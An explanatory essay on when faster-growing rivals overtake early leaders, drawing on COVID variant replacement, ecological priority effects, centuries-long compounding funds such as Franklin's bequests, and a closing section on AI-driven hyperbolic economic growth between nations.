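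Immunity mattered much more for Omicron. Before the slope changed in mid-December, Omicron was replacing Delta 16% faster among people with at least two vaccine doses than among the unvaccinated. Grabowski and colleagues showed that no one could have identified the cause from the early slope alone. In one of their models, Omicron was four times as transmissible as Delta. In the other, it was equally transmissible but could infect four times as many people. Omicron initially doubled every 2.5 days in both models, but infections peaked below 1% of the population per day in the first and above 3% in the second.

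An advantage that comes from immune escape shrinks as the new variant spreads. If 20% of people are susceptible to the old variant and 80% to the new one, and the two are otherwise equal, the new variant's R is four times the old one's. Once infections with the new variant have reduced the 80% to 40%, its R is only twice the old one's, assuming the old variant's 20% has not changed. Because the growth rate depends on the logarithm of R, the advantage per day has halved. An advantage in transmissibility is unaffected if immunity protects equally well against both variants, because the number of people susceptible to each then falls by the same proportion.

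People who have recovered from an old variant may also be immune to a new one, which is one way an early variant can block a later one. But because they are immune to the old variant too, it has to find new people to infect every few days, in competition with the new variant. A new variant that escapes this immunity can also infect people who are immune to the old one.

Later takeovers were mostly slower. *Integrated Analysis of the 2022 SARS-CoV-2 Omicron Lineage Replacement Dynamics in Connecticut* measured how long each new variant took to rise from 5% to 50% of cases. The first Omicron variant, BA.1, took 10 days, BA.2 took 20, and XBB, at the end of 2022, took 59. The growth advantage, calculated with the log-odds formula, fell from about 0.29 per day for BA.1 to about 0.05 for XBB.

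By March 2025, LP.8.1 had largely displaced XEC in Europe and North America, and by June two newer variants, NB.1.8.1 and XFG, were outgrowing LP.8.1, according to *Antibody evasion and receptor binding of SARS-CoV-2 LP.8.1.1, NB.1.8.1, XFG, and related subvariants*. *Global Emergence and Spread of the XFG SARS-CoV-2 Variant* reports that XFG rose from 7.4% of the world's sequenced samples to 22.7% in three weeks of May 2025, and puts its growth advantage at about 19% as of January 2026. The three-week rise implies a growth advantage of 0.06 per day, about a fifth of Omicron's early advantage. This figure is rough because it rests on only 1,648 XFG sequences in the final week and depends on which countries were sequencing.

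A variant that escapes immunity can still fail to overtake its rivals if the escape weakens it in other ways. BA.3.2, first identified in South Africa in November 2024, differs from the strains in the 2025–26 vaccines by 70 to 75 changes in its spike protein, the part that most antibodies target. *Early Detection and Surveillance of the SARS-CoV-2 Variant BA.3.2* reports that it had reached at least 23 countries by February 2026. Yet the World Health Organization had found no sustained growth advantage by December 2025. One possible reason, according to Gavi's *8 things you need to know about BA.3.2*, is that the variant may be less efficient at infecting cells.

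### Travel that looks like faster growth

A variant's share can also rise because infected people keep bringing it in from elsewhere. Suppose n people in a country have the variant and m more arrive with it each day. Its growth rate is its local rate plus m/n. If 10 infected people arrive each day, they add 0.1 per day to the growth rate when 100 people have the variant, which is as much as Alpha's whole advantage, but only 0.001 when 10,000 have it.

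B.1.177, also known as 20E (EU1), is the variant that Alpha displaced, and it owed much of its own rise to this effect. Hodcroft, Zuber and colleagues (2021) traced its path in *Emergence and spread of a SARS-CoV-2 variant through Europe in the summer*. Early outbreaks were among farm workers in north-eastern Spain in June 2020, just before European borders reopened. Over the summer, reported weekly cases in Spain rose from about 10 to 100 per 100,000 people, while most of Europe had very few. Holidaymakers carried the variant home, and by autumn it made up between 15% and 80% of samples in many countries.

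Hodcroft and colleagues tested whether travel alone could explain the rise of the variant 20E (EU1) by building a model in which it spread locally at the same rate as its rivals. They estimated the number of infected returning travellers from mobile-phone roaming data and case rates in the Spanish provinces, which gave about 380 introductions into the UK. The model reproduced the shape of the rise in many countries, with growth from July and a plateau after the summer. But the variant's actual final share was up to 11 times what the model predicted, depending on the country.

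The researchers attribute most of the shortfall to undercounted imports, since tourists may be more likely to be infected than the average local. German authorities recorded 2.2 times as many infections from Spain as the model predicted. Doubling the imports can explain a twofold gap but hardly an elevenfold one, although tourists from the countries with the largest gaps also tended to visit different parts of Spain.

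Later work found a small advantage after all. In England the variant kept gaining on its older rivals until January 2021, long after the holidays, and Vöhringer and colleagues estimated its extra growth at 8 to 12% per 5.1 days. In *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 variant fitness and the impact of interventions in England*, Hinch, Panovska-Griffiths and colleagues (2022) estimated that it was 14% more transmissible. *Statistical and agent-based modelling of the transmissibility of different SARS-CoV-2 variants* gives a figure of 20%.

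Travel still seems necessary to explain how fast 20E (EU1) spread. The range in Vöhringer and colleagues' estimate corresponds to a growth advantage of about 0.02 per day, and at that rate a variant needs 345 days to go from 1 in 1,000 cases to half. 20E (EU1) first appeared in the UK in July 2020 and made up about 65% of English cases by the end of October.

Researchers separate local growth from imports in several ways:

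- They compare many places at once. Alpha and Delta outgrew their rivals across England's local authorities, under the same restrictions and in similar populations, which a few busy travel routes would not produce.
- They leave out travellers. Vöhringer and colleagues excluded samples known to come from people in quarantine after a trip.
- They reconstruct the virus's family tree to count separate introductions. Delta and Kappa, both first detected in India, reached England at about the same time. By May 2021, each introduction of Delta had led to about ten sequenced cases, and each introduction of Kappa to fewer than five.
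- They look at how common the virus already was. Alpha spread across Europe in late 2020, when most countries had many cases, so imports could have added little to its slope.

Davies and colleagues also checked whether Alpha had simply started in regions where people met more often. Mobile-phone data and contact surveys showed no substantial difference.

### How a faster grower can die out by chance

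The log-odds line treats cases as a smooth quantity, but a new variant starts with one infected person, who may not infect anyone. A simple model gives the odds of an early end. Suppose that an infected person passes the virus on R times on average and can stop being infectious at any moment, with the same probability per day throughout. The next event is then a new infection with probability R/(1+R), or the end of the infectious period with probability 1/(1+R). After a new infection there are two chains of cases, and both have to die out for the variant to disappear. The probability q that a single case leads nowhere therefore satisfies

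q = 1/(1+R) + (R/(1+R))·q²

When R is above 1, a variant that starts from a single case dies out by chance with probability 1/R. A variant with an R of 1.5 therefore dies out two times in three, even if its rival has an R of only 1. The rival is safe because its thousands of cases will not all fail to spread at once. A large head start protects a variant from dying out by chance but does not make it grow faster.

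Whether a new variant survives its early days depends on its own R, the average number of people each case infects, rather than on its advantage over the established variant. If a lockdown holds the new variant's R below 1 for long enough, it disappears even if it is much fitter. Superspreading makes early loss more likely, because a few people cause most of the infections. If nine out of ten infected people infect nobody, at least 90% of single introductions end with the first case.

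Nobody knows how many fitter variants of SARS-CoV-2 have died out by chance after two or three cases, because such short chains of infection rarely leave a sequenced genome. Variants that survive are more likely to have had a lucky start, so their earliest growth tends to overstate their advantage. The Connecticut study measured growth only once a variant had reached 5% of cases, partly to avoid this randomness.

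The risk that a variant dies out by chance falls quickly as its cases accumulate. At an R of 1.5, the chance that 20 independent chains of transmission all die out is (2/3)^20, or about 0.03%. The chance is the same whether the 20 cases come from local spread or from 20 travellers who arrive one at a time over a summer.

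## Species that keep ground by arriving first

Many plants and animals that colonize new territory first can keep later arrivals out, because they occupy their space for a long time. A tree shades the soil beneath it for decades, and a full breeding colony has no nest sites left for newcomers. An established virus variant, by contrast, has to find new people to infect every few days, so a variant that arrives late can still take over.

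### How fast a population spreads

Suppose that a population grows at rate r wherever it has room, and that its members wander at random. The rate of dispersal, D, measures how far they wander. After t years, the average squared distance that an individual has moved along any one direction, such as east to west, is 2Dt. The population then spreads as a wave with the constant speed

v = 2√(rD)

The formula goes back to work by the geneticist Ronald Fisher in 1937. It comes from the thin outer edge of the wave, where individuals are too sparse to crowd each other. Suppose that density there falls off with distance x as e^(−λx), so that a larger λ means a steeper edge. At any fixed point, births raise the density at rate r, and arrivals from the more crowded side raise it at rate Dλ². If the edge keeps its shape while moving at speed v, the density at that point must rise at rate λv. So

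λv = r + Dλ²

v = r/λ + Dλ

The smallest possible v is 2√(rD), at λ = √(r/D), and a population that starts out in one place settles at this speed.

With r = 0.2 per year and D = 5 km² per year, the wave advances 2 km a year. The occupied area quadruples between year 10 and year 20, but between year 100 and year 110 it grows by only 21%. Area grows as t², even though numbers at each newly reached spot grow exponentially until the spot is full. (Rare long-distance journeys can make the spread faster than this.)

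The speed of spread depends on the square root of the growth rate r, so a rival that grows five times as fast spreads only 2.2 times as fast. On separate continents, the rival would end up with about five times the area, and the advantage of a head start would fade, as it does under any polynomial growth. On a shared continent, the result depends on what happens to individuals that land on ground that is already full.

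### Founder takes all

In 2013 the biologists Jonathan Waters, Ceridwen Fraser and Godfrey Hewitt proposed a "founder takes all" principle. A few early colonists multiply until they fill the ground, and later arrivals fail because they are outnumbered when they land. The biologists thought the same principle explained the return of plants and animals after the ice ages, the colonization of island chains and the human expansion out of Africa.

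Species that arrive first keep their ground mainly because they multiply before others arrive. Suppose ten colonists reach an island with room for 10,000 and grow at a continuous rate of 20% a year. If ten more of the same kind land ten years later, they find 74 residents and make up 12% of the population. Both groups then grow at the same rate, so the newcomers' share is still 12% when the island fills up. If the second group instead lands after 35 years, when the island is full, it makes up 0.1% of the population and has no room to grow.

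A faster-growing group has to catch up with the residents before the island fills. If the second group grows at 30% a year and arrives ten years after the first, the two are equal in size at about 4,000 members each, just before the island is full. If it arrives eleven years after, the island fills first and the residents keep the majority.

Some evidence comes from the genes of living populations. *Genetic Demixing and Evolutionary Forces in the One-Dimensional Stepping Stone Model* (2009) notes that genetic diversity falls with distance from the origin of an expansion, in humans and in many other species. Diversity fell because there were few founders, and the pattern has lasted for thousands of years. This suggests that later arrivals added little, although there may simply have been few of them.

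Arriving first may explain the distribution of *Mazzaella laminarioides*, a red seaweed on the coast of Chile. Quesada, Saenz-Agudelo and colleagues (2025), in *Fine Characterization of the Contact Zones of Mazzaella laminarioides in the Southeastern Pacific*, found two of its lineages in alternating patches along 225 km of shore. Sandy beaches separate the patches, and the lineages rarely interbreed. The researchers propose that earthquakes lifted stretches of the shore and that seaweed then recolonized them. If whichever lineage arrived first filled each stretch, the result would be a patchwork like this one. But nobody recorded the order of arrival, and the beaches also keep the lineages apart.

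### Sectors in a growing colony

Researchers can watch microbes colonize new ground from the start. In *Genetic drift at expanding frontiers promotes gene segregation* (2008), Hallatschek, Hersen and colleagues mixed two strains of the bacterium *E. coli* that differed only in the colour of a fluorescent protein. They put a droplet of about a million cells on a dish of nutrient jelly and followed the colony for four days. The colours stayed finely mixed where the droplet had been but separated into single-coloured sectors outside it, and only a few of these sectors reached the colony's final edge.

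Only cells within about 0.07 mm of the colony's edge were growing and passing on their genes to the next layer. Cells further in could not move, and the pattern behind the edge did not change. If every cell had kept doubling every 90 minutes, the population would have grown 18-quintillion-fold in four days. At the speed Hallatschek and colleagues measured, the edge advanced about 4.5 mm in that time.

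The two strains were equally fit, and cells from the successful sectors grew no faster than the original strain, so chance had decided which strain won. According to the physicist David Nelson, who worked on the experiment, chance takes about as many generations to eliminate one of two equal types in a well-mixed population as there are individuals. A million cells would need about a million generations, but they could go through only 64 in four days. The colours could separate so quickly because each stretch of the edge descended from very few cells.

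The surviving sectors were permanent. The boundaries between sectors wander sideways, and when two meet, they cut off the sector between them from the edge. But this wandering grows only as the 0.65th power of the distance travelled, while the circumference grows in proportion to that distance, so the boundaries eventually move apart faster than they wander and stop meeting. On a straight front, they would keep meeting until only one colour was left.

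Even a rare type can gain a lasting place in this way. In a colony founded by about 1,000 cells, 5% of them in the rarer colour, two spots of that colour grew into sectors that reached the edge. Strains that start in equal numbers don't always finish equal. In the computer model in *Founder cell configuration drives competitive outcome within colony biofilms*, two equal strains always finished equal when they covered the starting area evenly, but when they started as six small clusters in random places, the result varied widely from run to run.

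A faster-growing mutant can overturn the founders' advantage at the edge. In the model in *Life at the front of an expanding population* (Hallatschek and Nelson, 2008), a growth advantage pushes the boundaries of the mutant's sector outwards. If the mutants' front advances at speed w and their neighbours' at a lower speed v, mutants on the boundary can travel a distance wt in time t. They need vt of forward movement to keep up with the front, which by Pythagoras leaves √(w² − v²)·t of sideways movement. A mutant that spreads 10% faster therefore gains 0.46 mm on each side for every millimetre that the front advances.

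On a straight front 100 mm wide, such a mutant starting in the middle would take over the whole front after an advance of 109 mm. In a round colony, the edge gets longer while the mutants spread along it. By the same geometry, their sector covers a third of the edge when the colony's radius has grown tenfold since they appeared. It covers the whole edge only after about 950-fold growth, which is far more than a dish allows. A mutant that spreads twice as fast as the founders would cover the whole edge after sixfold growth. In both cases, the founders' descendants keep the ground behind the front.

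### Replacements in New Zealand

Ecologists can seldom remove a resident species to test whether a relative moves in. Polynesian settlers created nearly the same conditions in New Zealand by hunting several large coastal animals to extinction after they arrived around 1280.

The yellow-eyed penguin lives on the subantarctic Auckland and Campbell Islands and on the south-east coast of New Zealand's South Island. Conservationists long assumed that the South Island birds were the remnant of a larger ancient population. Boessenkool (2009), in *Spatial and temporal genetic structuring in yellow-eyed penguins*, tested this by comparing mitochondrial DNA, which is inherited from the mother. The samples came from 100 modern birds, 43 museum specimens and 42 prehistoric bones. Of the 34 prehistoric bones from the South Island, 31 belonged to a smaller, previously unknown species, the Waitaha penguin.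 Its DNA appeared in none of the later birds.

The other three bones belonged to yellow-eyed penguins and are Boessenkool's main evidence for blocking. If the bones came from vagrants, the species could already reach the South Island but did not settle there until the Waitaha penguin was gone. Competition between the two species would explain the delay.

New Zealand's sea lions have a similar history. Ancient DNA revealed a separate mainland lineage that died out between 1300 and 1500, according to the NZ Herald. Subantarctic sea lions may have recolonized the mainland within a century.

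Hunting removed the resident penguins and sea lions, but the newcomers that replaced them may have succeeded partly because the coast was colder and had fewer hunters. In *Did interaction between human pressure and Little Ice Age drive biological turnover*, Waters, Fraser and colleagues combined DNA from more than 200 ancient penguins and sea lions with 150 modern samples. They dated both replacements to around 1500, when the climate was cooling and the human population of southern New Zealand had fallen sharply.

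Fewer hunters cannot explain why the subantarctic lineages had not settled before 1280, when there were no hunters. A warmer climate might have kept them out, but both lineages still live on the mainland, long after the Little Ice Age ended. Vagrants could also have failed for lack of mates, an example of an Allee effect. *Spatial structure*, a 2026 review, describes such effects even in microbes, some of which need a minimum density to found a population. But the newcomers of around 1500 must have overcome the same problem. Blocking by the residents is therefore a plausible part of the explanation for both animals.

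Newer genetic work casts doubt on the penguin example. *Population genomics of yellow-eyed penguins uncovers subspecies divergence* (Guhlin, Wierenga and colleagues, 2026) draws on whole genomes from about 250 birds. The University of Otago, where several of the researchers work, reports that the mainland, Enderby Island and Campbell Island birds form three lineages that split between 5,000 and 16,000 years ago. The mainland birds therefore can't have split from either subantarctic population only 500 years ago.

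The mainland birds' ancestors could still have arrived late. The date of a split shows only when two lineages separated, so the ancestors may have spent the intervening millennia on another island. But if they were already on the South Island, the three bones may have come from residents, in which case the Waitaha penguin kept its relative scarce without excluding it. The DNA is still strong evidence that a different penguin became the common one on this coast after people arrived, but it is much weaker evidence that vagrants kept landing and failing to settle.

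Even if the Waitaha penguin clearly blocked a rival from the coast, it may have done so because it was there first, or because it was better suited to the coast and would have won in either order. Which explanation is right cannot be determined from bones, because the species arrived in only one order.

### When arrival order matters

Ecologists call it a *priority effect* when the result of competition depends on who arrived first. The standard model of two competing species, the Lotka–Volterra model, gives a simple condition. Suppose the ground can hold equally many of either species, and let a be the harm that one resident does to the newcomers' growth, relative to the harm that one newcomer does to it. On ground full of residents, a small group of newcomers grows at the rate

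r·(1 − a)

where r is the newcomers' growth rate on empty ground. If a is 0.8 and r is 10% a year, they grow at 2% a year and establish themselves. If a is 1.2, they shrink at 2% a year. Raising r tenfold changes these figures to plus 20% and minus 20%, so newcomers that were going to fail just disappear sooner. Fast growth wins a race for empty ground, but in this model it cannot open up ground that is already full.

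When each of two species harms the other more than it harms itself, whichever arrives first can keep the other out, much as the common type of molecule does when p is above 1. If only one species harms the other more than it harms itself, that species wins whether it arrives first or second.

The grey squirrel is a well-known example of a latecomer that wins. People brought it to Britain from North America from 1876 onwards, when red squirrels had lived there for thousands of years, and it has since replaced them in most of England and Wales. Grey squirrels digest acorns better than red squirrels do, and they carry a virus that rarely harms them but kills red squirrels. The red squirrels' head start did not protect them, because grey squirrels could multiply in woods that were already full of red squirrels.

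In a 2015 review, the ecologist Tadashi Fukami set out two requirements for priority effects. The available species must be able to exclude one another, either by using up what the others need or by changing the habitat. The first arrivals must also grow fast enough to do so before the others come. *The influence of explicit local dynamics on range expansions driven by long-range dispersal* shows the second requirement in a model of pioneers that land far ahead of the main population. When a pioneer's descendants took about as long to fill their patch as the second migrant took to arrive, or longer, other lineages got in and the pioneer's descendants no longer held the whole patch.

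The strength of the effect also varies with conditions, such as soil moisture in a study of riverbank plants that Fukami (2016) discusses. Founders may block only some newcomers. In the experiment reported in *Founders Can Increase Determinism of Community Assembly*, 15.3% of the types of airborne microbe found in the area settled within 15 days where founders were present, compared with 22.4% where there were none, a reduction of about a third.

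A newcomer with only a slight advantage can still take over occupied ground, but slowly. Fisher originally studied how a useful gene spreads through an established population. It spreads at a speed of 2√(sD), where s is the gene's growth advantage over competing variants. If a population enters empty land at 2 km a year with r = 0.2, a variant with an advantage of 0.002 spreads through it at 0.2 km a year. The variant would take 500 years to cross the 100 km that the first colonists crossed in 50.

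## Investment funds that compound for centuries

A fund that reinvests its income grows exponentially, so one that grows slightly faster than everyone else's money should end up owning nearly everything if it lasts long enough. Several people have set up funds to compound for centuries. The best documented are Benjamin Franklin's. He left equal sums to two cities with the same instructions, and two centuries later one fund was worth twice as much as the other.

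### Franklin's bequests to Boston and Philadelphia

When Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. The managers were to lend the money to young married tradesmen at 5% a year, then relend the repayments and interest. Franklin calculated that each fund would reach £131,000 after a hundred years. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works, and the other £31,000 would grow to £4,061,000 in the second century. His arithmetic was right, since £1 growing at 5% a year becomes about £131 in a hundred years.

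The Boston figures in the table come mainly from the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts in *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1960). The final Boston value comes from the audited accounts that the historian Bruce Yenawine cites in *Bicentennial* (2014). For Philadelphia, the 1907 figures come from Philanthropy Roundtable's *What "Miracle of Compound Interest"?* and the final value comes from DeLeon's *Divvying Up Ben* (1993). The returns are calculated from these amounts.

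| | Boston | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Bequest, paid in 1791 | $4,444 | $4,444 |
| Value before the withdrawal | $431,396 (1894) | $172,350 (1907) |
| Withdrawal | $329,300 | $133,076 |
| Final value | $4,646,613 (1989) | $2,256,952 (1993) |
| Yearly return before the withdrawal | 4.6% | 3.2% |
| Yearly return after the withdrawal | 4.1% | 4.8% |

Franklin's target for each fund was £4,061,000, or about $18 million at $4.44 to the pound, the rate at which Boston received its bequest. Boston reached about a quarter of that target and Philadelphia about an eighth. Yenawine's dissertation, *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue* (1995), likewise gives Franklin's forecast for the two funds together as $36 million. Carosa's *Ben Franklin Trusts* (2017) puts Boston's result at about 66% of the target because it converts the pounds at about $1.82, roughly the 1990 exchange rate.

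The withdrawals reduced Boston's final balance by a factor of 4.2 and Philadelphia's by 4.4, so they explain almost none of the difference between the funds. Without them, and with the same returns, Boston would have ended with about $19.6 million and Philadelphia with $9.9 million, still a ratio of about two to one. Franklin's forecast already allowed for a withdrawal, so the shortfall against it comes from returns below 5%.

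Most of the difference in returns came from management. In the mid-1830s each fund was nominally worth about $24,000. Boston's managers had put nearly all their money into an insurance company that paid about 5⅓% a year. Philadelphia's managers had lent their money to tradesmen, as Franklin wanted, but had not collected the debts. According to an 1837 council report, reprinted in Appalachian State University's *Philadelphia and Boston During the Early Times*, 19 of the 112 current borrowers had never paid anything back, and 58 of the loans might be too old to enforce. Schwartz (2009), in *Ben Franklin's Gift that Keeps on Giving*, adds that officials diverted some of Philadelphia's money to cover public debt.

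By 1951 Boston's fund was five times as large as Philadelphia's, but after that Philadelphia's grew faster, at about 6% a year compared with 4% for Boston's. Philadelphia was lending mostly for home mortgages. Boston began lending to students in 1962, at only 2% interest during their studies, and by the end loans made up three quarters of its fund. The difference in interest rates probably explains much of the reversal in growth.

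Both funds grew more slowly than the American economy. Output in the United States rose from about $190 million in 1790 to about $6 trillion in 1990, or 5.3% a year before adjusting for inflation. Even a fund that earned Franklin's 5% every year and paid nothing out would have shrunk relative to the economy.

### What volatility does to growth

Franklin assumed a fixed rate of interest, but the returns on most investments vary from year to year. If a fund gains 40% one year and loses 40% the next, its average return is zero, but it has shrunk to 1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84 of its starting size. Its long-run growth rate is approximately

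g = μ − σ²/2

where μ is the average yearly return and σ is the volatility, the typical distance of a year's return from the average. The square of the volatility is the variance. The formula follows from the fact that ln(1+x) is roughly x − x²/2 for a small return x. Compounding adds up these logarithms, so a swing in either direction costs about x²/2.

A fund with an average return of 8% and a volatility of 40% therefore has a growth rate of 0.08 − 0.08, or zero. A fund with an average return of 6% and a volatility of 15% has a growth rate of 0.06 − 0.011, or 4.9%. After a century, the typical fund of the first kind is worth what it was at the start, and the typical fund of the second kind has grown 131-fold. The *average* growth is still higher for the first kind, about 3,000-fold against 400-fold, because a few of the volatile funds become enormous.

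Chance also makes the crossover time uncertain. The expected gap between the logarithms of two funds' values grows in proportion to time, but the random part grows only with the square root of time, so the faster grower is reliably ahead only in the very long run. If the two funds above fluctuate independently, the volatile one has about a one-in-eight chance of being ahead after 100 years and a 1% chance after 400. When the funds are similar, the faster grower takes much longer to pull reliably ahead. If both have a volatility of 15% and their growth rates differ by one percentage point, the slower one still has a one-in-four chance of being ahead after 200 years.

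### The strategy that outgrows all others

In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how much a gambler should bet to make money grow as fast as possible. Suppose a gambler wins each bet with a probability of 60%, at even odds, and always stakes a fraction f of the money they have. The growth rate per bet is

G = 0.6·ln(1+f) + 0.4·ln(1−f)

The long-run growth rate is highest when the gambler stakes a fraction f = 0.2 of the money each time, which makes it grow by about 2% per bet. At f = 0.4, the money shrinks slightly over the long run, even though every bet is favourable. Staking everything each time gives the highest average, about 9,100 times the starting sum after 50 bets, but the gambler has a one-in-120-billion chance of winning all 50 and otherwise ends up with nothing.

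The mathematician Leo Breiman generalized Kelly's result in 1961. He compared an investor who follows the Kelly strategy, always choosing the bets with the highest expected logarithm of wealth, with one who follows a substantially different strategy. With probability 1, the ratio of the first investor's wealth to the second's goes to infinity. Breiman also showed that, in the limit of very large wealth targets, the Kelly strategy takes the least expected time to reach the target.

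If investors differ only in how they invest, the Kelly investor ends up with nearly everything, but this doesn't mean that everyone should invest that way. The economist Paul Samuelson objected that people have finite lives and care about more than who eventually gets ahead. A Kelly investor who can adjust the stakes continuously has a 50% chance of losing half their starting money at some point. Staking half as much reduces this chance to one in eight and keeps three quarters of the extra growth over a safe investment, which many people would prefer. Kelly's rule is ideal for someone who values every doubling of their wealth equally. A donor who thinks that every extra pound does the same amount of good should take more risk than Kelly recommends, and will probably end up poorer than the Kelly investor.

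### Which investors a market favours

Investors also differ in how much they spend. In a 1992 paper on which investors survive in a market, the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley set this difference aside by assuming that everyone saves the same fraction of their wealth. The winners are then the investors whose portfolios are closest to Kelly's. A well-informed but very cautious investor can therefore lose to a mistaken one whose errors happen to bring their portfolio closer to Kelly's.

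In a 2006 paper, Blume and Easley let people choose how much to save. They found that attitudes to risk no longer matter if total wealth is bounded and markets are *complete*, meaning that people can trade on every possible event. What matters is patience and accuracy. Each person spends up to the point where one more pound, weighted by their discount rate and by the probability they gave to the events that occurred, is worth its market price. Because A and B face the same prices,

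u′A / u′B = constant · e^((ρA − ρB)t) · PB/PA

Here u′ is the value a person gets from spending one more pound, ρ is the rate at which they discount the future, and P is the probability they gave to the actual course of events. If A is less patient than B and no more accurate, the right-hand side grows without limit. A's spending must then fall towards zero, because an extra pound can be worth enormously more to A than to B only if A has almost nothing.

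Patience can make up for mistaken beliefs. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and one investor knows this while another thinks the coin is fair. With one toss a year, PB/PA shifts in favour of the accurate investor by about 2% a year, the same figure as in Kelly's gamble. The mistaken investor can offset this with a discount rate two percentage points lower.

The result can fail when markets are incomplete. An investor who wrongly expects high returns may save more as a result and crowd out a better-informed rival. Attitudes to risk matter again in an economy that keeps growing, because people who strongly dislike uneven spending want to spend some of their future wealth now. The theorem also assumes that investors live forever, so a family would have to pass on its patience as well as its money, and a trust would need managers who follow the founder's instructions.

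### Patient philanthropy

The economist Philip Trammell applies this reasoning to charity. Most people and governments value benefits less simply because they come later. Trammell argues that a philanthropist who cares equally about people in every century should spend more slowly than others do, and may even do best to spend nothing at first, because impatient donors are already funding present needs. The patient philanthropist's share of total wealth then grows.

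Suppose everyone earns 5% a year, and a patient fund spends 1% of its wealth each year while everyone else spends 3%. The fund grows at 4% and the rest at 2%. If the fund starts with $1 billion and everyone else has $500 trillion, roughly the world's private wealth, the fund catches up after about 660 years.

Falling returns do not necessarily stop the fund from outgrowing everyone else. If the return drops from 5% to 3% for everyone, the fund grows at 2% and the rest not at all, so the gap between their growth rates is unchanged. The fund has a problem only if its own returns fall as it gets larger, because it runs out of good investments or moves prices whenever it trades. If its return fell by half a percentage point for every tenfold increase in its share of the world's wealth, its advantage would be gone when that share reached 2%.

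A tax on all wealth doesn't change the gap between growth rates, and a small tax on charities alone has little effect on it. *Whelan Estate* (1972) mentions the 4% annual tax that a 1969 American law imposed on private foundations. The tax applied to investment income, so it lowered a 5% return by only 0.2 percentage points. Private foundations must also pay out about 5% of their assets each year, which is a much bigger obstacle because a foundation earning 5% then can't grow.

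The law also limits how long a fund can accumulate. The traditional rule against perpetuities restricts private trusts to roughly a hundred years, according to The Nation's *How the Rich Can Keep Their Homes, Businesses, Artwork, and Wealth Tax-Free*. Some American states, including South Dakota and Delaware, now let them last indefinitely. The law lets charities last forever, which is why Franklin's heirs lost when they sued for his money in 1890. But courts can still stop a charity from saving for too long.

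Jonathan Holdeen, a New York lawyer, set up five trusts between 1945 and 1955. They were supposed to compound for 500 to 1,000 years and then pay for the government of Pennsylvania, so that the state would no longer need taxes. A passage quoted on the blog A Farmer in Ohio (2011) puts the projected value of one thousand-year fund at $424 trillion. In *Trust of Holdeen* (1979), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that the instructions to accumulate had been void from the start. By one estimate, the trusts had reached $12 million. The income went to a Unitarian association.

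A British fund had the more modest goal of compounding until it could pay off the national debt. Strachan (2022) identifies its anonymous donor as Gaspard Farrer, a partner at Barings bank. The fund grew from about £500,000 in 1928 to £600 million in 2022, while the debt rose from about £7.6 billion to £2.3 trillion. Helped by later gifts, the fund's annual growth rate was about 1.5 percentage points higher than the debt's, and at that pace it needed roughly another 560 years to catch up. In 2022 the High Court ordered that the money go towards the debt immediately.

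A fund can also outlast its purpose. By 1866, Boston had less than 1% of Franklin's money on loan to tradesmen, because few young men were still apprentices and borrowers struggled to find guarantors. Politicians tried to redirect the fund to a technical school in 1958 and to Boston University in 1977. The Supreme Judicial Court blocked both plans, and in *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1993) it awarded the money to the city and the state, as Franklin had intended. The legislature then gave the money to the technical school, according to a note added to a copy of a newspaper report by Nealon (1993).

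### A small yearly risk of loss

Confiscation, fraud, war or a change of purpose can end a fund from its founder's point of view. If the yearly risk is h, the chance that the fund lasts t years is e^(−ht). A fund that grows g faster than everyone else increases its relative size by a factor of e^(gt) if it survives, but the average factor, counting failed funds as zero, is only e^((g−h)t). The table applies this to the patient fund above, which grows two percentage points faster than everyone else.

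| Yearly risk of total loss | Chance of lasting 200 years | Chance of lasting 660 years | Average gain on everyone else after 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 82% | 52% | 45-fold |
| 0.5% | 37% | 4% | 20-fold |
| 1% | 14% | 0.1% | 7-fold |
| 2% | 2% | about 1 in 500,000 | none |

A 2% yearly risk of losing everything cancels the growth advantage on average. After 200 years, the surviving funds have gained 55-fold, but 98% of the original funds are gone. Partial losses also add up, and losing half the money once every 35 years slows growth as much as spending an extra 2% a year.

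The risk also weakens the case for waiting. A philanthropist who values each doubling of spending equally should spend a fraction of the fund each year equal to the discount rate, and a 2% yearly risk of losing everything adds two percentage points to that rate. The patient fund should then spend 3% a year instead of 1%. Everyone else also spends 3%, so even if the fund survived, it would grow no faster than their wealth.

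A philanthropist can reduce the risk by dividing the money among many funds. If 100 funds each have an independent 1% risk of failing each year, about 13 of them will probably still exist after 200 years, and the chance that none will is less than one in a million. But funds in the same country share its courts and politics. One ruling stopped all five of Holdeen's trusts from accumulating.

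## National economies with accelerating growth

In 2025 Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argued that once machines can do all the work that people now do, national economies would grow faster as they got larger, unlike an investment fund, whose rate of return doesn't rise with its size. The country that led in AI might then outgrow the rest of the world combined without fighting anyone.

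Davidson presents this as a possible route to a *decisive strategic advantage*, Bostrom's term for a lead that would let a country or other actor dominate the world. Military superiority is the obvious way to get such an advantage, but Davidson considers only the economics and leaves open whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

### How automation could speed up growth

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. An economy cannot turn its output into more workers, which is one thing that holds growth back. A company can spend its profits on a second factory, but the new factory needs staff too. If an economy adds machines but not workers, each new machine adds less output than the one before.

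AI and robots could remove this limit by letting an economy build labour as well as machines. More output could then be used to build more labour, which would produce more output. This loop alone gives only exponential growth, because doubling the robots and factories doubles output, and the next doubling takes just as long. Growth speeds up if technology improves as well. A larger economy can run more automated research, which makes every robot more productive, so the growth rate rises with size. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) notes that some models of this kind, reviewed by the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, produce hyperbolic growth when AI automates both production and research.

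Davidson illustrates the argument with the hyperbolic formula:

Y(t) = Y0/(1 − k·Y0·t)

Here Y0 is the starting output and k is a constant. The formula reaches infinity at the limit date, 1/(k·Y0), which comes sooner for an economy that starts larger.

Suppose that two economies start at 60 and 40 and neither trade with nor copy each other. The follower's limit date is one and a half times as far away as the leader's. When a fraction s of the time to the leader's limit date has passed, the formula gives

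leader/follower = 1 + 0.5/(1 − s)

| Time passed, as a share of the time to the leader's limit date | Leader's output | Follower's output | Size ratio | Leader's yearly growth rate, if it starts at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 40 | 1.5:1 | 3% |
| 50% | 120 | 60 | 2:1 | 6% |
| 90% | 600 | 100 | 6:1 | 30% |
| 99% | 6,000 | 118 | 51:1 | 300% |

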